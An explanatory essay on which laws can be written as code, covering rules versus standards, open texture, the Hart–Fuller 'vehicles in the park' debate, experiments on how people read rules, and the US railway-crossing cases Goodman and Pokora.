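# Rules, Standards and Open Texture: Which Laws Can Be Written as Code

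## What it takes to write a law as code

Laws differ in how much they settle in advance. A driver can work out before setting off what would breach a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, but a judge or jury works out afterwards what breached a duty to take "reasonable care". Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty of care a standard. Researchers have been writing statutes as computer programs since the 1980s, and a speed limit is far easier to code than a duty of care.

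Encoding means writing a legal norm as a formal program that takes the facts of a case and returns a legal result. Coders long treated this as literal translation. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe a shift among researchers towards treating it as interpretation, and some evidence supports that view. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They shared at most 10% of their terms and none of their rules when only exact matches were counted, and about half of the terms and 3% of the rules when matches in meaning were counted. Some of this variation is stylistic, since two programs can divide a provision differently and still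 return the same result in every case, but literal translation should leave less room for it.

Mistakes in encoding can do a lot of damage when a government runs the program. Australia's automated "robodebt" system raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect welfare debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Governments still build such software. Parts of the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, for example, exist as hand-made decision models that a computer can run, and *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) uses them to evaluate models that AI generates from the same text. Interest in encoding law also comes from the rise of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design agents to obey the law, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan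 (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof that an agent does so before it receives any government power. One way to get that proof, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to check each of an agent's actions against coded law, though this covers only the law that someone has managed to encode.

### A benefit payable from 66

Suppose a statute provides that a benefit is payable to any resident aged 66 or over. A program for this norm takes in the claimant's date of birth, the date of the claim, and whether the claimant is resident. It then tests two conditions:

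```
payable = (age on date of claim >= 66) and (resident)
```

A woman born on 3 March 1960 who claims on 10 April 2026 and lives in the country meets both conditions, so the program returns "payable". Her brother, born a year later, is 65 on that date, so the program returns "not payable". Nobody has to exercise judgement to get from the facts to the result.

Even so, the coder has to look up when a person legally reaches an age. Under the Social Security Administration's *Point at Which a Particular Age is Attained* (2026), an American reaches an age on the day before their birthday, so someone born on 1 January 1962 turns 65 on 31 December 2026. Leap days are another problem. A person born on 29 February has no 66th birthday on the calendar, because the year 66 years after a leap year is never a leap year. The program has to round to 28 February or 1 March. Catala, a programming language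 for legislation, halts by default with an error when a date needs rounding. In the age test that *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) works through, Catala's developers chose to round up. The choice affects one day's benefit, and the words "aged 66 or over" do not settle it. A legislature or agency can close each of these small gaps with one more sentence.

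Now replace the age condition. The benefit is payable to any resident "if it is reasonable to pay":

```
payable = (reasonable to pay) and (resident)
```

The program still runs, but someone must now type in whether payment is reasonable, which is the answer the program was meant to give. "Reasonable to pay" has become an undefined condition, meaning that the program does not break it down further and its truth must come from outside. The coder could try to avoid this by writing a formula, say that payment is reasonable when the claimant's income is below €300 a week. The program would then produce an answer without help, but it would be applying a different norm, which the coder made up.

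### From rule to standard

The two versions of the benefit are near opposite ends of a range from rules to standards. Most later literature on the subject starts from the definition given by Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer interested mainly in what each form of law costs. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he distinguishes the two only by when the law gets its content. The content of a rule is mostly fixed before people act, while that of a standard is mostly fixed afterwards by whoever judges the case. The difference is one of degree, so a legislature can move a standard some way towards being a rule by giving a partial list or stating the criteria a judge should use. A standard can also become more like a rule without a change in wording. If everyone knows that judges will follow a particular government study, Kaplow treats the norm as essentially rule-like already.

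Ireland's means-tested state pension is similar to the invented benefit, and its conditions cover much of the range. The Government of Ireland's *Operational Guidelines* (2020) require a claimant to be 66 or over, to be habitually resident, and to have weekly means of no more than €262.50. The age condition is a bright-line threshold, a rule that depends on one measurable boundary. The means test is a longer rule, but a program can reproduce the calculation every time. The first €20,000 of savings is ignored. Each €1,000 of the next €10,000 counts as €1 a week, each €1,000 of the following €10,000 as €2, and each €1,000 above that as €4. In the guidelines' own example, a pensioner, John, has €18,000 saved and sells a share of his house to a bank for €100,000. His €118,000 counts as €342 a week, so he loses the pension.

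"Habitually resident" belongs in the middle. According to the Government of Ireland's *Habitual Residence Condition* (2019), Irish law does not define the term but lists five factors to consider: how long the person has lived in Ireland or elsewhere, the length of and reason for any absence, the pattern of employment, the person's main place of interest, and future intentions. Officials know in advance which factors to consider, but not how much weight to give each. The means test raises a similar difficulty. It still counts savings that a claimant gave away "in order to" qualify, and bank statements cannot establish the claimant's reason.

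Kaplow distinguishes whether a law is a rule or a standard from how complex it is. Tax codes are rules and are enormously detailed, whereas a jury applying an open-ended standard to a modest claim may consider very little. Detail mostly adds to the work of encoding a law rather than preventing it. The four-band savings formula is longer than "if it is reasonable to pay" but far easier to program.

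### Five properties that people confuse

When critics complain that legal language is vague, they often mean several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to distinguish three of them.

The word "child" is general because it covers both boys and girls. Generality doesn't make a term harder to write as code. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, and a program can still test whether a number is prime.

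"Child" is also ambiguous because it can mean a person's offspring of any age or only their young offspring. Whether a supplement "for each child" covers a forty-year-old son depends on the reading. A coder has to choose between the two, and the context usually makes the choice easy.

The word "child", in the sense of a young person, is vague because it has borderline cases that no further inquiry could settle. For example, more information about a particular seventeen-year-old would not settle whether that person is a child. Legislatures often remove vagueness by setting a cutoff, which need not follow ordinary usage. The Irish pension includes a supplement for a "child" of up to 22 who is in full-time education. A coder who writes "under 18" where the statute has only "child" is also setting a cutoff, but without the authority to do so.

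Open texture is harder to anticipate. It is the possibility that a general term, however clear in ordinary cases, fails to settle a case nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart later made it central to the philosophy of law. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, repeat an example from Simon Blackburn. "Mother" was not a vague word, but medicine has made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to raise the baby, and the word's established meaning doesn't settle which of them is the mother. Waismann held that more accurate definitions can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. Some philosophers make an exception for scientific kinds such as gold, whose boundaries they expect science to discover. Even if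 they are right, the exception would help with few statutes, which deal mostly with things like houses, cars and employees. Once an unforeseen case arises, people can repair the term by deciding the case or by coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Until they do, a program with a single field for "mother" will keep returning results for cases the law hasn't settled.

A rule is defeasible if an exception can displace its conclusion, even when the meaning of its words is clear. Under the Irish guidelines, money in the bank counts towards means, but when a pensioner sells a home that no longer suits them and moves somewhere more suitable, up to €190,500 of the proceeds may be excluded. Programmers handle written exceptions like this one well, and Catala is built for them, using a logic of base cases and exceptions with priorities among them. Unwritten exceptions are difficult because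 a court may recognise one when a hard case arrives, but a coder cannot list them in advance.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

A program may also lack an answer because nobody knows what happened. A claimant for the invented benefit might have been born abroad and lost every record of the birth. The law is clear, but the date of birth is unknown. Courts handle this with the burden of proof, under which whoever has to prove a point loses if there isn't enough evidence. A coder can write that in as a default, although *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) cautions that such rules can be complex and are often unwritten.

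The law can remain in doubt even when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951. Burr had towed a poultry shed on iron wheels along a road behind a tractor, and the Road Traffic Act 1930 required pneumatic tyres on a "vehicle". The magistrates thought the shed was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, because iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. Both courts knew the facts, so more evidence would not have settled the question. A dictionary would not have helped much either, since the same shed might fall outside "vehicle" in a statute that taxed vehicles.

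The burden of proof does not solve this problem. A judge also has to reach a decision, and Linna and Linna note that a court is not allowed to answer that the law is unclear. A program can report that the law is unclear, and for a case like Burr's that may be the correct output, provided that a person with authority then takes over.

### Three tests of a faithful encoding

A faithful encoding gives the results the law requires, leaves open what the law leaves open, and uses inputs that do not already decide the legal question. An encoding can pass one of these tests and fail another.

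A program that encodes a law is usually tested against answers from someone who read the same statute, so it can score well by sharing that person's misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) instead uses Korean listed companies' annual reports, which state whether each company counts as a small or medium enterprise. Bae compared 10,901 of these yearly records with an encoding of the legal definition. The encoding agreed with 83 to 86% of them at first. Adding a single transitional provision, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, raised agreement to between 89 and 90%. A coder could easily miss that provision because it sits outside the main text of the law. Company disclosures are evidence of practice, but a whole industry can misread a law. Only courts can give an authoritative reading, and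 they do so only for the provisions that people litigate, so much of the law has no complete set of authoritative answers to test against.

Bae's comparison case from Germany better illustrates how a law can preserve openness. German hospitals need a minimum number of certain treatments to be entitled to perform them, but insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital. Over four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold hospital sites that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%. A program that checked only the number would have refused all of them. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" resist formalization by design, and attributes this to Hart's open texture. This conflates open texture with deliberate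 vagueness. A drafter who writes "reasonable" intentionally leaves a question for later, but open texture also affects words chosen to leave no question. A coder can therefore settle a question that the law left open without noticing it.

The test on inputs identifies programs that look automatic but depend on an official's judgment. In the invented benefit, for example, "resident" went into the program as a plain yes or no. If the legal test is the Irish one, an official must first weigh all of the person's circumstances, including the five factors, according to an answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2021). The official has therefore settled the hard part of the case before anyone enters the yes or no. A date of birth also comes from outside the program, but the program itself determines whether the person has reached 66, which is the legal question.

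For a standard, the tests of openness and of inputs conflict. If the coder makes "reasonable to pay" an input, the question stays open, but the program is given the answer it was supposed to work out. Replacing the phrase with a formula removes that input but closes the question. A coder can instead have the program stop at the phrase and pass the claim, with the relevant facts, to an official with the power to decide it. The official then applies the standard, and the code covers only the conditions around it.

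## No vehicles in the park: Hart, Fuller and the meaning of a rule

The phrase "reasonable to pay" plainly calls for judgement, so a coder can leave it to an official. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) calls the rule against vehicles in a park the most famous hypothetical in the common law world, though few programmers would expect trouble from the word "vehicle". Most words in a statute look just as easy to code. H. L. A. Hart, Oxford's professor of jurisprudence, used the park rule in a lecture at Harvard in April 1957, which he published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958). Lon Fuller, Harvard's professor of general jurisprudence, demanded a right to reply, according to Lacey (2008). The *Harvard Law Review* printed his answer, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), alongside the lecture.

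Hart and Fuller mostly argued about whether law and morality are separate. They also disagreed about whether a rule's words can ever settle a case without help from the rule's purpose, which is why the park example mattered. If the words never can, a program built from them alone has no sound basis even for keeping out a car.

### Waismann's porous concepts

Waismann's argument for open texture was about factual statements in general. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement means something only if observation can verify or falsify it. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) describes how Waismann used open texture to attack this theory. If verifying a statement means working through a list of observations, someone has to be able to finish the list, and Waismann thought nobody could when the statement used a word that describes physical things.

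Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, gathers Waismann's examples, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a substance that reacts chemically like gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Knowing how to use the words "cat" and "gold" in English is not enough to settle what to call these things. Waismann's explanation was that the description of a physical object, unlike that of a geometrical figure, can never be complete. However much someone records about a chair, there is more to find out, so a definition can rule out only the doubts that somebody has already thought of.

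The same contrast helps explain why an age limit is easier to encode than a ban on vehicles. Testing whether someone is 66 means comparing dates, and no undiscovered difference between two people born on the same day can affect the result. But objects that meet a definition of "vehicle" can differ in ways that nobody considered when writing it.

Waismann's German name for open texture was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and he described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. He did not consider it a defect, because a concept is good enough if it serves people's purposes. He himself made the comparison with law, calling a code that could resolve every imaginable conflict a utopian fantasy and saying that people usually notice gaps in a legal system only when particular events expose them.

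### Hart's core and penumbra

In this part of his lecture, Hart was answering the American legal realists, who in the 1930s had drawn attention to how much judges choose when they decide cases. Hart agreed that judges choose in hard cases, but he thought the realists had mistaken the hard cases for the whole of law.

Hart's imaginary rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers a car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argues that people could not use general words to guide one another unless each word had some standard instance to which it applied without doubt. These instances make up the word's core. A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core, and these share some features with the standard instance but lack others.

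Logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra. "No vehicle may enter, this is a vehicle, so this may not enter" is a valid argument, but someone has to supply the second premise, and Hart says that logic does not determine how to classify particular things. Likewise, a program can draw the conclusion without error once somebody has classified the object.

The US Supreme Court had already faced this difficulty in *McBoyle v United States* (1931), where it held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly got his example from this case.

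Hart used the park example again in 1961 in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, and gave two reasons why rules leave some cases undecided. The first is ignorance of fact. Legislators cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise. The second, which follows from the first, is what he called indeterminacy of aim. Legislators who ban vehicles have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have decided that quiet in the park is worth more than the convenience of driving through it. They have not decided whether quiet is worth more than the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car, because the question never came up. Whoever decides it later makes the rule's aim more definite and, in doing so, settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

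The point about aims is more troubling for a coder. More research might reduce ignorance of fact, but if the legislators had no view about toy cars, the records of their debates will not contain one, and a coder who fills the gap is making the choice for them.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* also explains why many rules work well despite this. A legislature can safely settle a matter in advance when few circumstances would make anyone want a different result. Killing is Hart's plainest example, since the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to state. Driving on the left or right is another, since it hardly matters which side the law requires as long as everyone uses the same one. Reasonable care is different because the precautions worth taking vary too much with the situation. Stopping to look and listen before crossing is usually a trivial burden, but not when the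 driver is taking a bleeding man to hospital. Hart's distinction is a better guide to what can be written as code than the plainness of the words. "Vehicle" is a plain word, but people have many different reasons for bringing wheeled things into a park.

### Language or policy

Scholars still disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by open texture. Bix points out that Waismann was thinking of wholly new experiences, while Hart's legislators happened to be thinking about cars and could easily have imagined roller skates. Thornton also finds Hart's idea closer to ordinary legal vagueness, and blames some of the confusion on the English translation, which dropped the words "of concepts". Schauer complains that a generation of law professors used "open texture" as a grander word for vagueness, and that Hart encouraged them by writing "vagueness or 'open texture'" without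 saying whether he meant one thing or two.

Hart said that judges need discretion. Bix reads this as an argument about policy, that judges could apply rules without discretion but the results would be bad. Hart can also be read as saying that language makes discretion unavoidable, and he did describe natural languages as irreducibly open-textured.

The best evidence for Bix is that Hart describes how to remove the discretion and warns against doing so, which he would not have needed to do if he believed that language makes fixed definitions impossible. In 1958 he imagined a judge who picks out three features of a standard vehicle (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every context. Hart noted that this judge would have to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. In 1961 he called the technique freezing the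 meaning of a rule. He granted that it brings some certainty, but objected that it settles future issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

Bix's reading also protects Hart from an objection that Bix attributes to the philosopher Gordon Baker. Baker thought the argument from language was circular, because Waismann's notion rests on the assumption that no rule can put its own application beyond doubt, and so can't be used to prove that rules leave room for doubt. A policy argument does not depend on that assumption.

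On the policy reading, Hart was warning about formal conditions as well as natural language, so a coder can't escape his argument by replacing English with formal conditions. The three-feature test is already nearly a program, and the problem is that it returns an answer for toy cars although nobody has thought about them.

Bix also notices that Hart's subject throughout is "we": we frame the rule, meet the unforeseen case and make our aim more definite. Hart seems to imagine a single body that both makes the rule and applies it. A park authority can uncontroversially revise its own regulation when a toy car turns up. Doing so is more awkward for judges, who apply rules that others made, and a coder employed by an agency or a software company usually has less authority than a judge.

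### Fuller's reply

Fuller attacked Hart's account of the core and had little quarrel with the penumbra. He took Hart to mean that interpretation is mostly finding out what a single word refers to, and that the word keeps the same standard instances whatever the rule is for. Fuller thought this was wrong even for cars. He argued that we don't need to stop and consider the park rule's purpose when a car arrives, because a noisy car would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to protect quiet or people on foot. The words alone seem to decide the case only because every likely purpose leads to the same result.

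To separate the rule's words from its purpose, Fuller needed a standard vehicle that no likely purpose of the rule would exclude. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belonged in the core or the penumbra. If a truck is a standard vehicle in every context, Hart's theory seems to put it in the core and keep it out of the park, although it would disturb nobody.

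Fuller's next example was a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. A program that tested for sleep, even with a perfect sensor, would fine the passenger and release the second man.

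The station example shows that a rule can fail its purpose by being over-inclusive, covering cases the purpose does not reach, such as the passenger, or under-inclusive, omitting cases it does reach, such as the man with the blanket. Fuller treats the two alike, but a court has more reason to hesitate over the man with the blanket, because punishing someone a criminal statute does not cover is a more serious step than sparing someone it does. Hart mentions the view that fairness requires courts to give the words of a criminal statute the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person.

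Fuller's last example is the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to". The word "improvements" means almost nothing here. It refers to patients if the sentence ends with "the head nurse", and to buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". The other words also depend on one another, since an improvement has to be something a person can report, and what counts as a report depends on why somebody wants the information. Fuller concluded that a judge interprets a provision as a whole by asking what it is for, rather than word by word.

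This shows that a coder cannot encode statutes using a shared dictionary that gives each word one meaning. The poultry shed in *Garner v Burr*, which might be a vehicle in one statute and not in another, supports the same conclusion. But the fragment weakens Hart's argument less than Fuller supposed. Once the sentence mentions the head nurse, "improvements" has clear instances again, and a nurse can recognise many of them without asking each time why the rule exists. Readers may need the rule's purpose to learn what a word means in a provision, yet not need it again for every case.

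### Clear words and bad results

Schauer defends Hart's core by correcting both men's examples. He argues that the truck is a poor choice because something that cannot move may not be a vehicle at all. A tank with its moving parts welded together looks more like a former vehicle. Fuller's truck still runs, but because it is bolted to a pedestal, a defender of Hart could say that it is no longer in the core. The same argument would not work for the sleeping passenger, because sleep is a physiological state and he was in that state.

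Schauer finds the same clarity in *Riggs v Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statute on wills did not exclude murderers, and the majority and the dissenting judge agreed that its words, taken literally, gave Palmer the inheritance. The majority refused to let him have it. Since the judges agreed on what the words meant but not on the outcome, the words evidently had a meaning independent of the result anyone thought right.

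Schauer also answers Fuller's charge about single words, arguing that Hart's claim works equally well for sentences and that Fuller's own example relies on it. The truck memorial is a striking example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought to cite the rule.

Schauer concludes that a rule's words can be clear and still lead to a bad result, and that a legal system has to decide what to do when this happens. Some courts correct the result, as in *Riggs*. Others let it stand, as the US Supreme Court did in *United States v Locke* when it held people to a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. A system may accept such results because the alternative is to let every judge, official and police officer rewrite rules they think are mistaken,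 and some of those people will be wrong.

Schauer therefore distinguishes linguistic open texture, where an unexpected case makes the words uncertain, from what might be called legal open texture, where the words are clear but the law may still not follow them. Fuller's passenger and Palmer's inheritance are examples of the legal kind. Hart had come close to saying that all rules have legal open texture. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* holds that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule, even if nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Schauer sees this as a common lawyer's habit of thought. Judges may always add exceptions to judge-made rules, but a legal system can deny them that power over statutes.

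According to Schauer, Hart later conceded, in the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, that the line between core and penumbra need not come from language. A legal system could draw it by the rule's purpose or its makers' intention, and such a system might well allow the memorial truck. The remaining dispute was whether purpose must play this part in anything that deserves to be called law, as Fuller thought, or does so only in some legal systems.

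The evidence on this question favours Hart's later view. *Riggs* and *Locke* come from the same country, and both are law there. So nobody can judge from a statute's text alone whether a program is faithful to it. Encoding the *Locke* deadline literally would have matched the Supreme Court's decision, but encoding the New York statute on wills literally would have given Palmer his grandfather's property, which the court in *Riggs* refused to do.

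### The park rule as a program

The park rule looks like the simplest encoding imaginable:

```
forbidden = (vehicle) and (taken into the park)
```

"Vehicle" is an undefined condition, so someone has to type in whether each object is one. To avoid that, a coder could use the three features that Hart listed as a warning:

```
vehicle = (normally used on land) and (can carry a person)
          and (can propel itself)
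```

The program now needs nothing but physical facts. Suppose that five objects arrive at the gate.

| Object | Program's result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Forbidden | None |
| Bicycle | Allowed | The word leaves the case in doubt |
| Ambulance on an emergency call | Forbidden | The word is clear but the result is bad |
| Working truck, for a memorial | Forbidden | The word is fairly clear but the purpose does not apply |
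| Electric scooter | Forbidden | The makers of the rule never considered it |

The rule excludes the car on any theory. Hart would say that a car falls within the core meaning of "vehicle", and Fuller would say that every plausible purpose of the rule requires keeping it out.

It is doubtful whether a bicycle is a vehicle, so the program's answer depends on which definition the coder chose. One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which covers a bicycle but also a pram and a wheelbarrow. A coder can also look for the word's ordinary meaning by searching a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people use it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that in such a search "vehicle" referred mostly to cars, rarely to bicycles and never to aeroplanes. Two careful coders can therefore reach opposite results for the same bicycle if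 one uses a dictionary and the other a corpus. More recently, researchers have put such questions to language models.

This kind of failure is fairly easy to manage because people can anticipate it. Hart listed bicycles as a doubtful case without waiting for a dispute about one. A coder can do the same and have the program refer every bicycle to an official.

Referral does not help with the ambulance or the truck, since nobody doubts that an ambulance is a vehicle. They need exceptions, and the coder can write "unless responding to an emergency" only after thinking of emergencies. The two cases need different kinds of exception. If the rule exists to prevent accidents, a truck on a pedestal does not threaten that purpose, so a court could admit the truck by reading the rule in light of it. An ambulance driving fast across a park does threaten it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020),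 in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, point out that someone loyal only to the rule's purpose ought to keep the ambulance out. The reason for letting it in, that a life matters more than the risk to people in the park, comes from outside the rule. Giving the program a statement of the rule's purpose would therefore deal with the truck but not with the ambulance.

The makers of a rule from 1958 did not foresee the electric scooter. "Can propel itself" was then a fair way to pick out heavy, noisy and fast things. Small electric motors broke that connection, and the feature now also picks out light machines like the scooter. The scooter is unforeseen only in Hart's mild sense, since his electric toy car comes close to it and a careful drafter might have thought of it. But the program cannot detect that its definition is out of date. It returns "forbidden" for both the scooter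 and the car, and nobody reading the two results could tell that legislators had decided only the case of the car.

A more cautious program would forbid only things on a list of clear vehicles, allow only things on a list of clear non-vehicles, and refer everything else to an official. The scooter would be referred, and the official might compare it with objects that courts had already classified. This takes more of officials' time, and someone at the gate still has to decide whether a new machine is on a list. They might classify a heavy electric scooter with a seat as a motorcycle. The lists also do not help when the rule's words are clear but the result is bad, because trucks and ambulances would both be on the list of vehicles.

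### What people make of text and purpose

Hart and Fuller both relied on what seemed obvious to them about cars and trucks. Struchiner and colleagues tested whether other people agree, in four studies with Brazilian volunteers, most of them recruited through social media. The results show how far a program that follows the text would depart from the judgement of the people who live under the rule, though they do not establish what any legal system requires.

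In the first study, 272 participants considered an invented restaurant whose owner banned dogs after one had annoyed the customers. Each participant judged four of eight possible visitors. Ninety per cent said that a quiet dog in a handbag broke the rule, although participants thought it would be little bother. Only 27% said the same of a robot dog, although participants thought it would be much more annoying. So most participants followed the text when it conflicted with the owner's purpose.

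Participants were as sure that the guide dog was a dog as they were about the dog in the handbag, and they rated it no more annoying. But only 48% said that it broke the rule, 42 percentage points fewer than for the handbag dog. Neither the text nor the owner's purpose can explain this gap. Many participants seem to have made an unwritten exception for blind customers, much as most people would for the ambulance.

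In the second study, 200 people judged four rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles and Fuller's ban on sleeping in the station. The researchers varied separately whether someone broke the text of the rule and whether they defeated its purpose. The probability that a participant found a violation was 0.62 when the text covered harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and 0.22 when the conduct defeated the purpose but fell outside the text (under-inclusion). Fuller's theory, as the researchers interpret it, predicts the reverse. About half of the participants had some legal training, and their answers followed the same pattern as the others'. A program that applied the text literally would still disagree with more than a third of the judgements about over-inclusion.

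Participants in those studies had also answered separate questions about the text and the purpose, which might have made them more analytical than usual. The third study therefore gave 175 people 24 borderline cases and asked each person only one kind of question. In one case, the law banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictated messages to his phone and caused a crash. Some participants judged whether he had broken the law, others whether he had sent a text message, and others whether he deserved blame. Across the 24 cases, judgements about whether the rule was broken correlated about equally with judgements about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61). This is consistent with Hart, who expected people to look beyond the words in borderline cases.

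The fourth study tested clear cases again, with 364 participants, to see whether the additional questions had caused the difference. Participants rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule on a seven-point scale. Without a question about blame, they rated over-inclusion at 3.46 and under-inclusion at 3.54, which is no real difference. When they could also say whether the person was blameworthy, over-inclusion rose to 4.58 while under-inclusion stayed at 3.45.

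Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's idea of a rule may include both its text and its moral purpose, with the balance depending on how the question is asked. Or their idea may be purely textual, and they may deny that a harmless person broke a rule because they don't want to condemn them. The second explanation fits the fourth study a little better, because only judgments about the harmless cases changed, and they changed when participants had another way to say that the person had done nothing wrong. If that explanation is correct, some answers that seem to support purpose actually reflect a view about punishment. An encoding of the rule could accommodate that view by returning "rule broken" and letting a person decide the penalty.

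The researchers caution that their participants were mostly Brazilian, that several of the rules concerned matters such as shoes in the house, and that people may think differently about legal rules. Later American experiments deal with law more directly. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse recruited 4,500 people in the United States, along with a sample of law students, to test linguistic canons, the traditional guidelines courts use to interpret statutes. They gave participants hypothetical cases designed to trigger each canon, to see which canons match how ordinary readers understand a legal text.

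*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* challenges the assumption behind many such appeals to the public, that people take the words of a law in their everyday sense. Lay readers frequently assume that a word in a statute has a legal meaning, even when they use the same word differently in everyday speech. The article therefore argues for a presumption in favour of legal meaning, and disputes the claim that reading statutes in their everyday sense gives the public fair notice of the law. A coder who defined "vehicle" by asking people what they call a vehicle could learn how they use the word but not how they understand it in the rule, since they might expect the park authority to have its own definition.

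## Careful driving in two courts: a rule found too rigid and a standard found too vague

A coder who replaces "reasonable to pay" with an income limit is making law without authority. Courts have that authority and sometimes use it to turn a standard into a rule. In 1927 the US Supreme Court did so for drivers at railway crossings, and seven years later it withdrew most of the rule. In 1998 Montana's supreme court had to decide whether the state could punish drivers under a speed law that set no numerical limit.

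### Holmes's rule for railway crossings

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck towards a crossing he knew well, in daylight, when a train killed him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), he had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and the train was doing at least 60. His widow sued, saying that a railway building 243 feet up the line had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. The railway answered that Goodman's own carelessness had caused his death. This defence, contributory negligence, could at that time defeat a claim entirely. The trial judge left the question to the jury, which found for the widow.

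Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, reversed the judgment. He accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but wrote that a clear standard of conduct should be "laid down once for all by the Courts". He reasoned that anyone who drives on to a railway track knows the train will not stop for him, and held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle.

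```
negligent = (cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near)
            and not (stopped and got out to look)
```

A witness can say whether a driver got out. A coder could use measurements to approximate the first condition, which sounds more like a matter of judgement. A train at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet a second. If a truck needs five seconds to cross, its driver must be able to see 440 feet of empty track from a place where he can still stop. Anyone could have measured this in 1927, and by the widow's own account Goodman had no such view, so the program would have reached the same result as Holmes.

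### Pokora's truck

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had to drive across four tracks laid along a city street. Boxcars on the first track, a siding, hid the main line. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), he stopped, looked and listened. He heard no bell or whistle, although Illinois law required trains to sound one for the last quarter of a mile before a crossing. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit him at 25 to 30 miles an hour. Because he had not got out to look, the trial judge followed *Goodman* and ruled for the railway without sending the case to the jury, and the appeal court agreed.

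Holmes's rule gives the same answer, since Pokora could not see the main line and stayed in his seat. Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained why that answer was wrong. Drivers seldom get out to look, and doing so is often useless. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so one out of sight when the driver looked could reach the crossing as he drove on to it. Getting out could also be dangerous. If Pokora had left his truck on the siding, the railway might have shunted the boxcars into it. If he had left it by the kerb, whatever he saw would have been out of date by the time he walked back.

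Stopping again once he could see past the boxcars might not have helped either. Only eight feet separated the siding from the main line, the locomotive overhung its rails by perhaps two and a half or three feet, and Pokora sat about five feet behind the front of his truck. By the time he could see up the line, the front of the truck may already have been in the train's path. The railway had to prove that Pokora was careless, and it had not proved the truck's dimensions, so the Court resolved the doubt in his favour.

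Hart's driver was taking a bleeding man to hospital, an emergency that outweighed the precaution. Pokora had no emergency, but the precaution might have made him less safe. The rule was therefore over-inclusive even when judged only by its purpose of keeping drivers from being hit by trains.

A coder might try to save the rule by adding "unless getting out would be useless or dangerous". Part of that exception can be calculated. If a driver needs thirty seconds to walk back, set off and clear the track, he has to see a quarter of a mile of empty line. But whether getting out is useless or dangerous also depends on where he can leave the truck, whether anyone is about to move the boxcars, and what might come from the other direction while his back is turned. Cardozo wrote that the balance of advantage "depends on many circumstances, and can be easily disturbed". An exception wide enough to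 cover them all would be close to a test of whether it was reasonable to stay in the truck, which is the question Holmes had tried to remove.

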